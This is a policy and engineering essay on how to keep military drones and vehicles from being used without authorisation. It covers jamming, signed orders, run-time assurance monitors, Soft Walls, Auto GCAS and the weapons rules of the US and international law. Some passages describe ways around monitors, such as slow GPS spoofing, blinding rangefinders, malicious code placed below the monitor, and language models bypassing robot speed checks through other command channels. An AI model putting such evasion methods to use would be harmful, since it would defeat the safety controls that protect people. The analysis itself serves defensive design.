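Nuclear planners have long struggled with a similar conflict, known as the always/never dilemma. A nuclear weapon must always work when a legitimate leader orders its use, and it must never work otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. A code that only the president can release makes a rogue launch less likely, but if an attack kills the president or cuts the lines to the missile crews, a legitimate order may never arrive. Giving the code to commanders in the field solves that problem, but it means more people could use the weapon without an order.

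For a drone, "always" means that it flies and strikes when officials have ordered it to, and "never" means that it does neither without such an order. When a gate can't confirm permission, it can fail closed, which disables the function and protects "never", or fail open, which leaves the function enabled and protects "always". If vehicles need fresh permission in flight, a gate can't protect both under jamming, because jamming disarms a fleet whose gates fail closed and unlocks one whose gates fail open.

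The balance between preventing unauthorized use and ensuring that valid orders work is different for drones than for nuclear weapons. One unauthorized nuclear explosion could kill hundreds of thousands of people, so a government may reasonably accept some risk that a valid order fails. A single stray drone might kill a handful of people, while an army that uses thousands of drones a day would immediately suffer from every failed order. Commanders would therefore push hard for drones that always carry out valid orders. Their argument is fairly good for one drone, but weaker for a fleet in which the same fault or planted code could affect every vehicle on the same day.

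Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, addresses the jamming objection in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He proposes that a weapon should lose permissions immediately when its link, navigation or sensors become unreliable, and regain them only slowly. Otherwise an enemy could switch a jammer on and off, and the weapon might recover full permission after one brief clean signal. He concedes that an enemy who knew about this rule would jam continuously to create a safe area. He therefore suggests deciding before the mission which functions the weapon should keep. A weapon that had lost permission to attack might still navigate, watch a target, reposition or return.

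This is a sensible compromise if the danger is in the warhead. But it still lets the vehicle navigate and reposition, and a vehicle that can ram needs no other permission to fly into a building. Removing that permission too would mean landing or crashing the vehicle whenever someone jammed it. Oktenli offers an argument rather than a trial, so his essay doesn't show how often real jamming would force this choice.

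### What orders signed before launch cost

The usual military reply is to finish the signing before launch, so a jammer has no message to block. If the drone also has no radio receiver, a remote hijacker has no control link to take over, which makes the drone safer.

One drawback is that officials can't cancel the flight of a drone with no receiver once it is in the air. An arming gate that relies on an earlier order has the same problem. The ministry's 2020 draft would let those who control an area of airspace cancel a flight in an emergency.

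Commanders would also want signed orders in reserve. A headquarters that expected to lose contact with its officials would ask them to sign orders now for next week's flights, covering broad areas because nobody yet knew the targets. An insider who obtained one of those orders could launch without forging anything. Limiting each order to one named vehicle and one use would reduce the damage, and a short expiry would reduce it further, but a unit that might be cut off couldn't accept a short expiry.

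Area limits also bring back the jamming problem if the gate relies on satellite navigation. If the gate closes when the position is uncertain, jamming disarms the fleet again. If it stays open, the area limit stops working when the vehicle is most likely to be lost.

A time limit is much harder to attack, provided that the gate keeps its own clock rather than using satellite time. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by only a second or two a day, and no radio signal can change it. But a time limit restricts distance only loosely. An attack drone flying at 50 m/s needs 67 minutes to reach a target 200 km away, so its order has to last at least that long. In that time it could reach anything within 200 km of the launch site, an area of about 126,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Greece. With no receiver on board, nobody on the ground could narrow that area after launch, so any tighter limit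 would have to come from equipment on the drone that can restrict its motion without relying on satellites.

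## Can onboard limits on motion stop a vehicle from being used to ram?

A laser rangefinder in a drone's nose measures the distance to whatever is ahead without relying on satellites. A small computer could use that measurement to keep the drone from approaching a wall too fast to stop in time. Officials wouldn't have to approve each movement, because the same limit would apply throughout every flight.

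The hard part is telling an attack from ordinary flying, because a delivery to a hospital roof and an attack on the hospital can begin with the same motor commands. A monitor therefore has to predict where the vehicle will go and how fast it will be moving when it gets there.

A multirotor's speed on arrival distinguishes landing from ramming fairly well. A 10 kg drone has 5 joules of kinetic energy when it lands at 1 m/s and 2,000 when it hits a roof at 20 m/s. Winged aircraft are harder to judge because they land fast. One that touches down at 50 m/s is moving as fast as the attack drone in the collision table, so the monitor also has to determine whether the surface ahead is a runway.

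### Run-time assurance step by step

Engineers call the general method run-time assurance: a simple trusted monitor overrides a complex controller when the controller is about to break a set limit. The controller might be a learned program, a conventional autopilot or a human pilot, and the method is meant to work even if that controller is faulty or malicious. On a vehicle, the monitor repeats these steps many times a second:

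1. The untrusted controller proposes a command, such as a steeper dive.
2. The monitor measures the vehicle's position, speed and direction.
3. It predicts the path the vehicle would follow if it obeyed the command briefly and then began a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking or turning away.
4. If the whole path stays within the limits, the monitor passes the command on.
5. If the path would break a limit, the monitor takes over and starts the fallback.

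The prediction has to include the fallback because a vehicle can be inside its limits and already be moving too fast to stay there. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues express this condition as a single number in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). Let x be the vehicle's current state, including its position and speed, and let h(x) be its margin from the nearest limit. Let φ(θ, x) be the state the vehicle would reach after θ seconds of the fallback. The last ingredient is h_b, the margin by which a state belongs to a small set that the fallback can maintain indefinitely, such as steady level flight. Then

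h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ(T, x)), the smallest h(φ(θ, x)) for θ from 0 to T }

If h_I is zero or more, the vehicle could begin the fallback now, stay within its limits for T seconds, and finish in a state it can hold.

The Guardrails system takes over gradually. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the mix of the proposed command and the fallback. At 0 the pilot or program has full control, and at 1 the fallback does. The system is designed to leave the pilot alone until the aircraft approaches a limit.

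### How much room a vehicle needs

For a vehicle that can stop, the simplest limit is a separation rule:

d − vt − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

Here d is the distance to the nearest person or structure ahead, v is the speed, t is the delay before braking begins, and a is the braking deceleration. The second term is the reaction distance and the third is the braking distance.

A winged aircraft can't stop in the air, so it has to turn. The radius of a level turn is v²/(g tan φ), where φ is now the angle of bank and g is the acceleration due to gravity. An aircraft heading straight at a long wall needs the reaction distance plus one radius to avoid it. The table assumes a delay of half a second.

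| Vehicle | Speed | Fallback | Reaction distance | Distance to stop or turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow ground vehicle | 15 m/s | Brake at 5 m/s² | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 30 m |
| Truck at motorway speed | 25 m/s | Brake at 5 m/s² | 12.5 m | 62.5 m | 75 m |
| Fast multirotor | 50 m/s | Brake at 10 m/s² | 25 m | 125 m | 150 m |
| Attack drone | 50 m/s | Turn at 45° of bank | 25 m | 255 m | 280 m |
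| Uncrewed jet | 250 m/s | Turn at 45° of bank | 125 m | 6.4 km | 6.5 km |

The figures for winged aircraft are too low, because an aircraft takes time to roll into a turn and the wind can carry it towards the wall. In the roughly eight seconds the attack drone needs to turn through 90 degrees, a 15 m/s wind behind it would push it another 120 m, raising the total distance to 400 m. Banking at 60 degrees would shrink the turn radius to 147 m, but the wings would have to produce lift equal to twice the drone's weight, and a cheap airframe may not be strong enough.

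The separation rule also covers the hospital roof. With braking of 5 m/s² and the same delay, a multirotor may descend at no more than 7.8 m/s when it is 10 m above the roof, and no more than 1.5 m/s at 1 m. A normal landing satisfies the rule nearly all the way down, with an allowance for gentle contact at the end, whereas a ramming dive breaks it well before impact. The monitor can therefore distinguish the two without any data on the flight software's goal.

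Many cars and trucks already have automatic emergency braking, which compares distance with closing speed in much the same way. It helps inattentive drivers, but drivers can typically override it by steering or pressing hard on the accelerator. An attacker at the wheel can do the same, so a version meant to stop deliberate ramming would need to remove that override.

### Fences, speed caps and height limits

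A geofence is a boundary on a stored map that the vehicle must stay inside or outside. The order's scope can set the boundary, and the monitor can enforce it by predicting the vehicle's path. The fallback matters as much as the boundary. In simulations reported in *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026), drones flying at 5 to 50 m/s began to descend 1 km before the fence and reached zero altitude exactly at it. The fastest drone had 20 seconds to come down. If it kept its forward speed, it would hit the ground at 50 m/s just inside the fence and could injure anyone there.

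*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) uses a more suitable fallback for a winged aircraft, a turn onto a circular path that stays clear of the fence. In its simulation, a controller that blended the proposed command with the fallback kept the aircraft inside. But along the boundary, the blending parameter kept switching between 0 and 1, and the aircraft rolled back and forth. A hijacker might cause the same oscillation on purpose by holding a drone against the fence. Both results come from simulations, which don't cover every way that real sensors and airframes can fail.

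Speed caps make every other limit easier to enforce. If a monitor held the 19-tonne truck to 5 m/s near people, the truck's kinetic energy would fall from 5.9 MJ to 0.24 MJ and its stopping distance from 75 m to 5 m. The truck could still crush someone at that speed. A speed cap would help less with a winged drone, which has to stay above its stalling speed.

A minimum altitude suits winged drones better. A maximum altitude mainly protects other aircraft, but a floor 300 m above the ground prevents the drone from hitting ordinary buildings or people until it enters an approved landing corridor. The monitor has to start pulling the drone up before it reaches the floor. A drone diving vertically at 50 m/s, with a net upward acceleration of 20 m/s² during the pull-out, would descend another 150 m, including the half-second delay. In a 45-degree dive, it would descend about 54 m.

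Caps on motion also need complete mediation, meaning that every command that could affect motion must be checked. In *ROSClaw* (2026), Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues connected language models to three kinds of robot through a program that checks each proposed action. On a small wheeled robot, it rejected direct speed commands above 1 m/s. Because a model could get around this check by using another command channel or changing the robot's settings, they blocked every channel not on a permitted list. They also provided a separate emergency stop and an optional laser guard that blocks forward motion within 0.35 m of an obstacle.

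These numbers suit a slow robot. At 1 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², it can stop within 0.35 m. A truck at 15 m/s covers that distance in about 0.02 seconds. Cardenas and colleagues say that collision avoidance requires further layers, and their speed check alone would let a robot push slowly into someone.

### Soft Walls

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed motion limits for airliners after the 2001 hijackings. Salon's *A no-fly zone for terrorism* (2001) describes his plan, called Soft Walls. Each aircraft would carry a map of forbidden zones and find its position with satellite navigation and gyroscopes. Near a zone, the flight computer would begin to push the aircraft away. The pilot could resist at first, but the push would grow until the aircraft could no longer turn towards the zone. FlightGlobal reported that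 Phantom Works, Boeing's advanced research division, was collaborating on the project.

Lee wanted no override of any kind. A hijacker in the cockpit could use an onboard switch, and an override from the ground would depend on secure communications and on the people authorized to use it. He also wanted pilots to keep as much control as possible outside the zones, and preferred this to proposals for landing hijacked aircraft by remote control.

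Pilots disliked the plan. One airline pilot told Salon that he could accept software that prevented a stall, but not software that took over navigation. Duane Woerth, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, said that any component may fail at the worst time, so crews must be able to overcome the failure (Richard, *Soft Walls Technology Fights Terrorism*, 2003). Lee described a case in which an engine catches fire near a forbidden zone, and the software might send more fuel to the burning engine to steer away. Asked about emergency landings in a city, he said that no emergency could justify landing on Fifth Avenue, even if everyone aboard would otherwise die.

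That rule is hard to impose on an airliner but much easier to accept on an uncrewed vehicle, where the army loses only a machine and possibly a mission if the vehicle obeys the fence. Drones also avoid one of the practical obstacles. Richard reported that pilots steered most airliners of the time mechanically, without a computer between the pilot and the controls. A drone already steers electronically, so designers have a place to put the monitor.

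Woerth's objection still applies to people below the drone, because a faulty monitor could steer the drone into a real wall while avoiding an imaginary one. Someone also has to decide which places to protect, and Lee called that partly a political, military and ethical question. For a weapon, officials would have to sign the map of protected places as well as the order. Otherwise, an insider could remove a town from the map.

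Slashdot's *Automagic No-Fly-Zone Enforcement* relays an ABC News report about a ride with a working Honeywell prototype. This is second-hand evidence that the system was built, but it doesn't establish how well the prototype worked.

### Automatic rescue from a crash

Automatic takeover has a much longer record on US fighter jets. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rescues pilots who have lost consciousness or become disoriented. It locates the jet over a stored terrain map and predicts whether the jet will hit the ground. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. It acts only at the last moment to avoid interrupting pilots who are flying low on purpose.

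Engineers tested the system for both successful recoveries and false alarms. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one F-16 test campaign included 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes the last flight, which crossed Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada at low altitude to check for unwarranted pull-ups.

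The system entered service in 2014. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Both organizations helped develop the system, and their counts may differ only because they were published at different times.

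What counts as a save is less clear on the F-22, which has a different version of the system. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves and Lockheed Martin only one. In one disputed case, the system sounded a warning and the pilot recovered without an automatic takeover. In the other, it took control of a jet diving at 800 mph, 4,520 feet above the Pacific. The jet lost 2,790 feet (850 m) during the recovery and came within 1,730 feet of the water.

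These rescues are good evidence that a monitor can take over a fast aircraft without causing more trouble than it prevents, but much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker. The rescued pilots wanted to survive, and Auto GCAS lets a pilot override it, so a malicious pilot could presumably still crash on purpose. A terrain map also doesn't show where people are standing, and a building can rise well above the mapped ground.

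The idea doesn't require a large aircraft. *Small UAV Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design Considerations* (2015), by Sorokowski, Skoog and colleagues, reports flight-test results for a version on small uncrewed aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners have combined ground avoidance with a system that avoids other aircraft, as Weber describes in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). A vehicle that could be used as a weapon would need both functions, since a drone can ram an airliner without going near the ground.

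### Pilots who tried to break the limits

The Guardrails tests are closer to the ramming problem because the pilots deliberately opposed the monitor. Singletary and colleagues installed it on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight-control software. They ran 14 scenarios over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base, with limits on g-force and altitude, a geofence, and combinations of these. The monitor enforced every limit, including when the pilot tried to break it.

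Fourteen scenarios are too few to reveal a rare failure. If each one had an independent 10% chance of failing, all 14 would have succeeded 23% of the time. In the test, the pilot could attack only through the cockpit controls. A hijacker with a radio or an insider with tools might falsify the aircraft's position or go around the monitor. The VISTA also carries a crew, so the flights don't show how the method would perform on a small drone with cheap sensors. Singletary and colleagues cite more directly relevant earlier work, which used blended filters to keep fast quadcopters inside a geofence.

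Guardrails uses a monitor to adjust commands before they reach the aircraft's existing control software. This is sensible when the untrusted controller is a pilot or an AI program that sends commands to that software. It wouldn't stop malicious code in the control software, because that code could change a command after the monitor approved it. To stop such code from ramming the aircraft into something, designers would have to put the monitor between the flight computer and the motors or control surfaces. The monitor would also need its own processor and power supply, and the flight software must not be able to update it.

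An experiment on industrial controllers supports putting the last check close to the machinery. In *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues tested what happens when an operator pauses a production line just after a program has sent it a command. Checks that used a copy of the line's state sometimes missed the pause, even when it came more than 100 milliseconds after the command. A check inside the controller that held the actual state eliminated these misses. The researchers used software controllers and did not claim to establish physical safety, but the timing problem would be the same on a vehicle, and a drone flying at 50 m/s travels 5 m in 100 milliseconds.

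### Ways around an honest monitor

A monitor that works correctly can still receive false information. Lee acknowledged that someone could carry a suitable radio aboard and make satellite navigation useless. False satellite signals are worse because the monitor may not detect them. It can check them against a position calculated from accelerometer readings, but the error in that position grows quickly. A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. An attacker who gradually shifted the reported position by 600 m over ten minutes might therefore go unnoticed. If the monitor kept the vehicle another 1.8 km inside the fence to allow for this error, the 2 km corridor in the earlier flight order would have no usable space.

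A rangefinder avoids this problem because it measures distance directly, without relying on the satellite receiver. It also detects buildings newer than the map. But an insider can cover or misalign it, so the monitor must stop the vehicle when the reading is blank or implausible.

People are harder to detect than walls. In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide that spans 60 degrees, a person half a metre wide covers about six pixels at 150 m, the fast multirotor's stopping distance, and about three at 280 m, the attack drone's. Recognition software may miss someone that small in the image or partly hidden by a tree. The software is also usually far too complex to meet Anderson's requirement that people can analyse and test the trusted part completely. A rangefinder is simpler because it reacts to any solid object, but it would also stop a truck for tall grass.

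On roads, better sensors can't solve the problem of a truck swerving into someone beside it. Suppose a truck passes a pedestrian at 15 m/s, with 2 m between the truck's side and the person. The separation rule allows this because nothing is in the truck's path. If planted code then swerves the truck with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², it reaches the pedestrian in about 1.2 seconds. Even if a monitor detected the swerve immediately and braked half a second later, the truck would still be moving at about 12 m/s when it hit. The monitor would have to control the steering too, or keep trucks close to walking pace whenever people are beside the road. A supply unit would probably accept that speed limit inside a base but not on a public highway.

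A geofence protects nobody inside the permitted area, but the separation rule still applies there if the sensors detect the target in time. A hijacker who can't ram a crowd could still hold a multirotor above it until the battery runs out, so the monitor must enforce a battery reserve large enough to reach a clear landing site.

None of these limits makes an improvised explosive safe. A vehicle can stop 5 m from a crowd, as the rule requires, and a payload with its own trigger can still explode there. Motion limits can keep the vehicle further away only if the place is already off limits on the map or in the signed order.

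### Permission to collide

Interceptors and one-way attack drones have to break the separation rule to do their lawful job. Leaving the monitor off them would remove it from the vehicles best suited to ramming. A better design would keep the monitor on and require a signed exception before it allowed a collision.

For an attack drone with a fixed target, the exception could cover a small area around it. Everywhere else, the monitor would enforce the 300 m floor and turn the drone away from obstacles. A hijacker who took over halfway along a 200 km route could still steer the drone but couldn't dive it into a town. However, the drone could crash outside the target area if it ran out of fuel.

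As with other area limits, if satellite navigation is jammed, either the weapon can't strike or it needs an exception that effectively covers the whole route. The monitor could get an independent position by comparing camera images with stored photographs, as Russia's V2U reportedly does, but this would add more complicated software to the part that everyone has to trust.

An interceptor can't have a fixed target area because its target moves. Its exception could instead specify what it may hit, for example an object at least 100 m above the ground and moving faster than 30 m/s. This would exclude pedestrians, houses and nearly all trucks. It would allow the interceptor to hit a Shahed flying at 50 m/s, but also a light aircraft with people aboard, which can fly at the same speed and height. The operator would still have to identify the target, and a hijacker could use the exception to ram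 such an aircraft.

The monitor must also leave the interceptor enough room to recover from a miss. A 315 km/h interceptor that can brake at 10 m/s² needs about 430 m to stop, including the half-second delay. If it dived vertically at a drone flying 100 m up and missed, it would hit the ground. If the exception limited its descent to 20 degrees, its downward speed would be about 30 m/s, and it could stop descending within 60 m. The interceptor could not attack as steeply, but it could still chase the drone from behind.

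## Do existing rules count an unarmed vehicle as a weapon?

A signed exception for collisions treats hitting something as a use of force that somebody has to authorize. Most military rules require that authorization for weapons, which they usually identify by what a vehicle carries or what it was built to do. If an unarmed truck doesn't count as a weapon, those rules give an army no reason to control its motion, however much kinetic energy it has.

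The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets that an operator has selected. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, pointed out that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". An organization that wants to develop such a weapon must pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption.

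The 2023 version works the same way. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive systems don't need this review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it when the military need is urgent.

Two of the directive's requirements resemble parts of an authorization gate. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for more input. Designers must also protect it against cyberattack and tampering to a degree that suits the harm an unauthorized party could do. The directive doesn't require a signed order, but an engineer could reasonably propose a gate to meet either requirement.

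Neither requirement applies to the supply truck. The directive excludes "unarmed platforms", whether a person or software controls them, and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. It also excludes mines, unguided munitions, "munitions manually guided by the operator", unexploded ordnance and cyber capabilities.

### An order to ram

If a commander orders an unarmed supply drone to fly into an enemy radar, the directive still doesn't apply on a literal reading, because the drone carries no weapon and the exclusion for unarmed platforms has no exception for how people use them. The glossary doesn't define "unarmed". For "weapon system", it refers to the department's dictionary, which has long described a combination of one or more weapons with the equipment needed to use them, so a drone without a weapon doesn't fit that description.

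The opposing reading is that the order turns the drone into a weapon. The directive covers the application of "kinetic" force, which includes a collision. But this wording supports the reading less than it seems to. The military also uses "kinetic" for bombs and bullets, and the clause covers only force applied by weapon systems, so it doesn't settle whether the drone is one.

The US Army's THAAD interceptor is a weapon even though it has no explosive warhead. It destroys ballistic missiles by hitting them. "Armed" therefore can't simply mean "carrying explosives", and a drone built to ram other drones belongs in the same category as THAAD even if it carries none.

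The directive's exemptions from senior review also depend partly on how the military intends to use a system. Just Security notes that doctrine and policy alone can lead the military to field a fully autonomous weapon as semi-autonomous. If intended use can change how a weapon's autonomy is classified, it could arguably also change whether a vehicle counts as a weapon. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has revealed little about how it applies the directive to particular systems, so no public record of decisions settles the question.

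The literal reading seems right for a truck an army bought to carry supplies. The case for calling it a weapon becomes much stronger once planners prepare to ram things with it. But the senior review happens before development and fielding, and an order to ram may come years later. Commanders must get approval before using or modifying a weapon system in a way that needs senior review, but an officer who regards the truck as unarmed would have no reason to think this duty applied.

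Both readings depend on what the army intends, which is a more serious weakness for an authorization gate. A hijacker or planted code could steer the truck into a crowd without changing what the army bought it for. The truck could do as much harm as it would under a deliberate order, but the directive wouldn't have required any official to prepare for it.

### The hand-flown attack drone

A hand-flown attack drone is plainly a weapon, since it carries a warhead and its pilot steers it into the target. But it seems to fall outside the directive, which excludes munitions that the operator guides manually. The directive gives wire-guided munitions as an example, and drones that trail an optical fibre fit that almost exactly. If officials instead classed the drone as an armed platform, the exclusion wouldn't apply, but the directive would still cover only its autonomous or semi-autonomous functions.

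Small changes in software can move the same airframe between categories. The table gives the most likely treatment of each case.

| Vehicle and use | Likely status under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply truck in normal use | Outside, as an unarmed platform | No |
| Supply truck that a hijacker drives into a crowd | Outside, because the army never intended this use | No |
| Supply truck that a remote driver rams into a target on orders | Disputed | No on either reading |
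| Supply truck sent to ram targets that its software chooses | Disputed | Only if its use makes it a weapon system |
| Attack drone flown by hand to impact | Outside, as a manually guided munition | No |
| Attack drone that homes in on a target the pilot selected | Semi-autonomous weapon system | No |
| Attack drone that chooses its own target | Autonomous weapon system | Yes, unless an exemption or waiver applies |

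This pattern follows from the directive's purpose, which is to reduce the chance that autonomous functions lead to unintended attacks. When a pilot flies the drone all the way to impact, few decisions are left to software. That is a sensible reason to exclude the drone from a policy on autonomy, but the drone still needs a gate because a hijacker or a rogue pilot can use the manual controls too.

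### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of a Washington Post report, described the Pentagon as still revising the directive after that deadline. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 exclusions probably still apply.

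The memorandum contains no instruction to keep or drop them. Public proposals have mostly concerned autonomy rather than armament. Just Security wants the Pentagon to explain how tightly operators must define a group of targets, and where AI systems that plan operations fit. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that links sensors to strikes as a weapon system. That would extend the definition well beyond munitions to include command software, but it would still not cover an unarmed truck.

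Other parts of the memorandum could affect unarmed vehicles sooner. It requires all AI technologies adopted by the national security agencies to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This requirement applies to an AI program driving a supply truck as much as to one aiming a missile. It wouldn't cover a truck with a conventional autopilot, and it doesn't specify what the corrective action has to be.

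The same section could also conflict with some gates. It orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. If a gate stays closed until a fresh message arrives in flight, an enemy could keep it closed by jamming the signal. Orders signed before launch would avoid the conflict, provided that the government, not the manufacturer, held the signing keys.

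A planned Autonomous Warfare Command may change who applies the rules. Under the 2023 directive, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies design, test and legally review weapons, while combatant commanders must use them within the approved limits. According to a leaked document described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the new command is supposed to have "service-like authorities" and begin operating by October 2027. If it both bought and used drones, it would need to take on both sets of duties, and it might then decide whether its own vehicles counted as armed.

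### Weapons reviews in international law

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers more than the American directive does. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty applies whether or not the weapon is autonomous, so a new hand-flown attack drone needs a review.

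Whether a truck is a weapon also matters less because the protocol covers a new "means or method" of warfare. An army that adopted a plan to ram enemy positions with supply trucks would arguably have adopted a new method of warfare, even if it had bought the trucks years earlier for another purpose. The United States is not a party to the protocol, and its own directive requires legal reviews only for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. On the literal reading, that requirement would not cover the ramming plan.

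An Article 36 review would probably do little to close the gap that an authorization gate leaves. Reviewers assess whether the state's intended use would be lawful, and ramming a military target often would be, so they could approve the method without checking whether an outsider could take over the trucks. If the army never planned to ram anything, it would have no new method to review, even though the trucks could still be used that way.

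### The text negotiated in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report sets out what Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls "elements for an instrument", which could become the basis of a treaty.

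The description under discussion is based on what a system does, which News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarizes as the ability to select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. A vehicle that used its sensors to pick out a person and ran them over would fit that summary. A hijacked truck under remote control wouldn't, because a human chooses the target, and neither would a truck driving to preset coordinates.

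Even a vehicle that picks its own victim may fall outside the formal text. Working drafts from 2024 and 2025 described an autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components. As under the American rules, an unarmed vehicle qualifies only if its body counts as the weapon. Delegations kept changing the text until the last day of the September session, so the final wording may differ.

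Some of those changes removed safeguards. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which also relays the Washington Post's reporting, says that the American and Russian delegations succeeded in removing requirements that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably". A rule that a human must verify targets identified by AI was also removed. Of these, the reliability requirement would have helped most against a software fault, though only in systems that counted as weapons.

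The convention's Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed to a call by 163 states for negotiations. The description could therefore still change, and a delegation concerned about ramming would have time to propose wording that covers it.

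### Armament or hazard

Civil drone rules are based on the damage a vehicle could do, so they cover a camera drone even though it is unarmed. The FAA limits for flights over people depend on the injury an impact would cause, and India classifies drones by mass. But these rules apply only to civil aircraft, so an army's supply drone can fall outside both them and the weapons directive. US military test ranges set risk limits for inert debris, which shows that armed forces can also regulate by hazard, but those limits apply to tests and don't cover supply convoys.

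The main argument for the narrow military definition is that it limits the number of reviews. A hazard test with a low threshold would cover nearly every machine that moves. A 500 kg warehouse robot moving at 1 m/s has 250 joules of kinetic energy, about three times the 80 joules that European regulators allow for one class of drone. If every such machine needed two rounds of approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, those officials would have less time to review weapons that choose their own targets. Logistics and reconnaissance units would also wait longer for equipment that mostly keeps soldiers out of danger.

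The Pentagon already worries about such delays. A September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone equipment calls for legal reviews of weapons within ten days and exempts non-weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. In a corrected version issued in November, the Pentagon told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Because the department is trying to shorten its weapons reviews, it is unlikely to want to add thousands of trucks to them.

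That is a good argument against sending trucks through weapons review, but a much weaker one against controlling who can move them. The 19-tonne truck from the collision table has about 500 times the kinetic energy of the interceptor, and it can become armed in the time it takes someone to load it. An army could keep the legal definition of a weapon and write a separate rule requiring authorization for any vehicle that is armed or can exceed a set impact energy. This would avoid most of the dispute over whether ramming turns a truck into a weapon.

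The rule would need both an energy condition and an armament condition. Energy alone would miss a 1 kg quadcopter carrying a grenade, and armament alone would miss an unarmed truck. Mass would be easier to measure than energy, but it would not distinguish a 3 kg interceptor at 315 km/h from a 3 kg parcel drone at 36 km/h, even though the interceptor has 77 times the kinetic energy.

If the threshold were 10 kilojoules, a figure chosen only for illustration, the quadcopter in the collision table would fall below it and the other five vehicles would exceed it. If a supply unit promised to drive its trucks at 1 m/s, each truck would have 9.5 kilojoules and the rule wouldn't cover it, even though it could still go faster. The calculation would therefore have to use the highest speed the truck can physically reach, unless a limiter that the driving software can't change keeps it slower.

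## Which functions must sit behind the check, for which vehicles and against whom?

A rule based on armament and impact energy would identify which vehicles need authorization, but engineers would still have to decide which functions to lock on each one. They could list every way an unauthorized user might cause serious harm with the vehicle, then choose gates that block at least one necessary step in each. Engineers call the set of blocked steps a cut set.

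### Finding a cut set

People who study attacks on factories and power plants already use a calculation of this kind. *Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) represents a plant as a graph that shows which sensors, programs and machines depend on which others. In its example, a machine c1 needs a program d. That program needs the output of another program, b, and a reading from either of two sensors, a or c. Later work on the same method, *Assessing Cyber-Physical Security in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), gives the conditions for the machine to work as

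c1 ∧ d ∧ ((a ∧ b) ∨ (b ∧ c))

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The attacker wants the cheapest way to make this formula false. Disabling d would cost 10 units of effort, but disabling both sensors costs less and stops the machine just as well.

A weapon designer can use the calculation in reverse. The formula then lists the conditions for serious harm, and the designer looks for a way to make it false whenever there is no valid order, with the least total burden, including expense, weight and mission delays. Let each path P be the set of functions an attacker needs for one kind of harm, and let G be the set of functions behind the gate. G is a cut set if it contains at least one function from every path whose harm h(P) is above an agreed limit.

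In a factory, the attacker succeeds by stopping a machine. Stopping an aircraft's engine can be harmful too, so the designer also has to list harms that begin when a function fails or a gate closes. A gate that cuts the engine in flight would add another way to cause harm.

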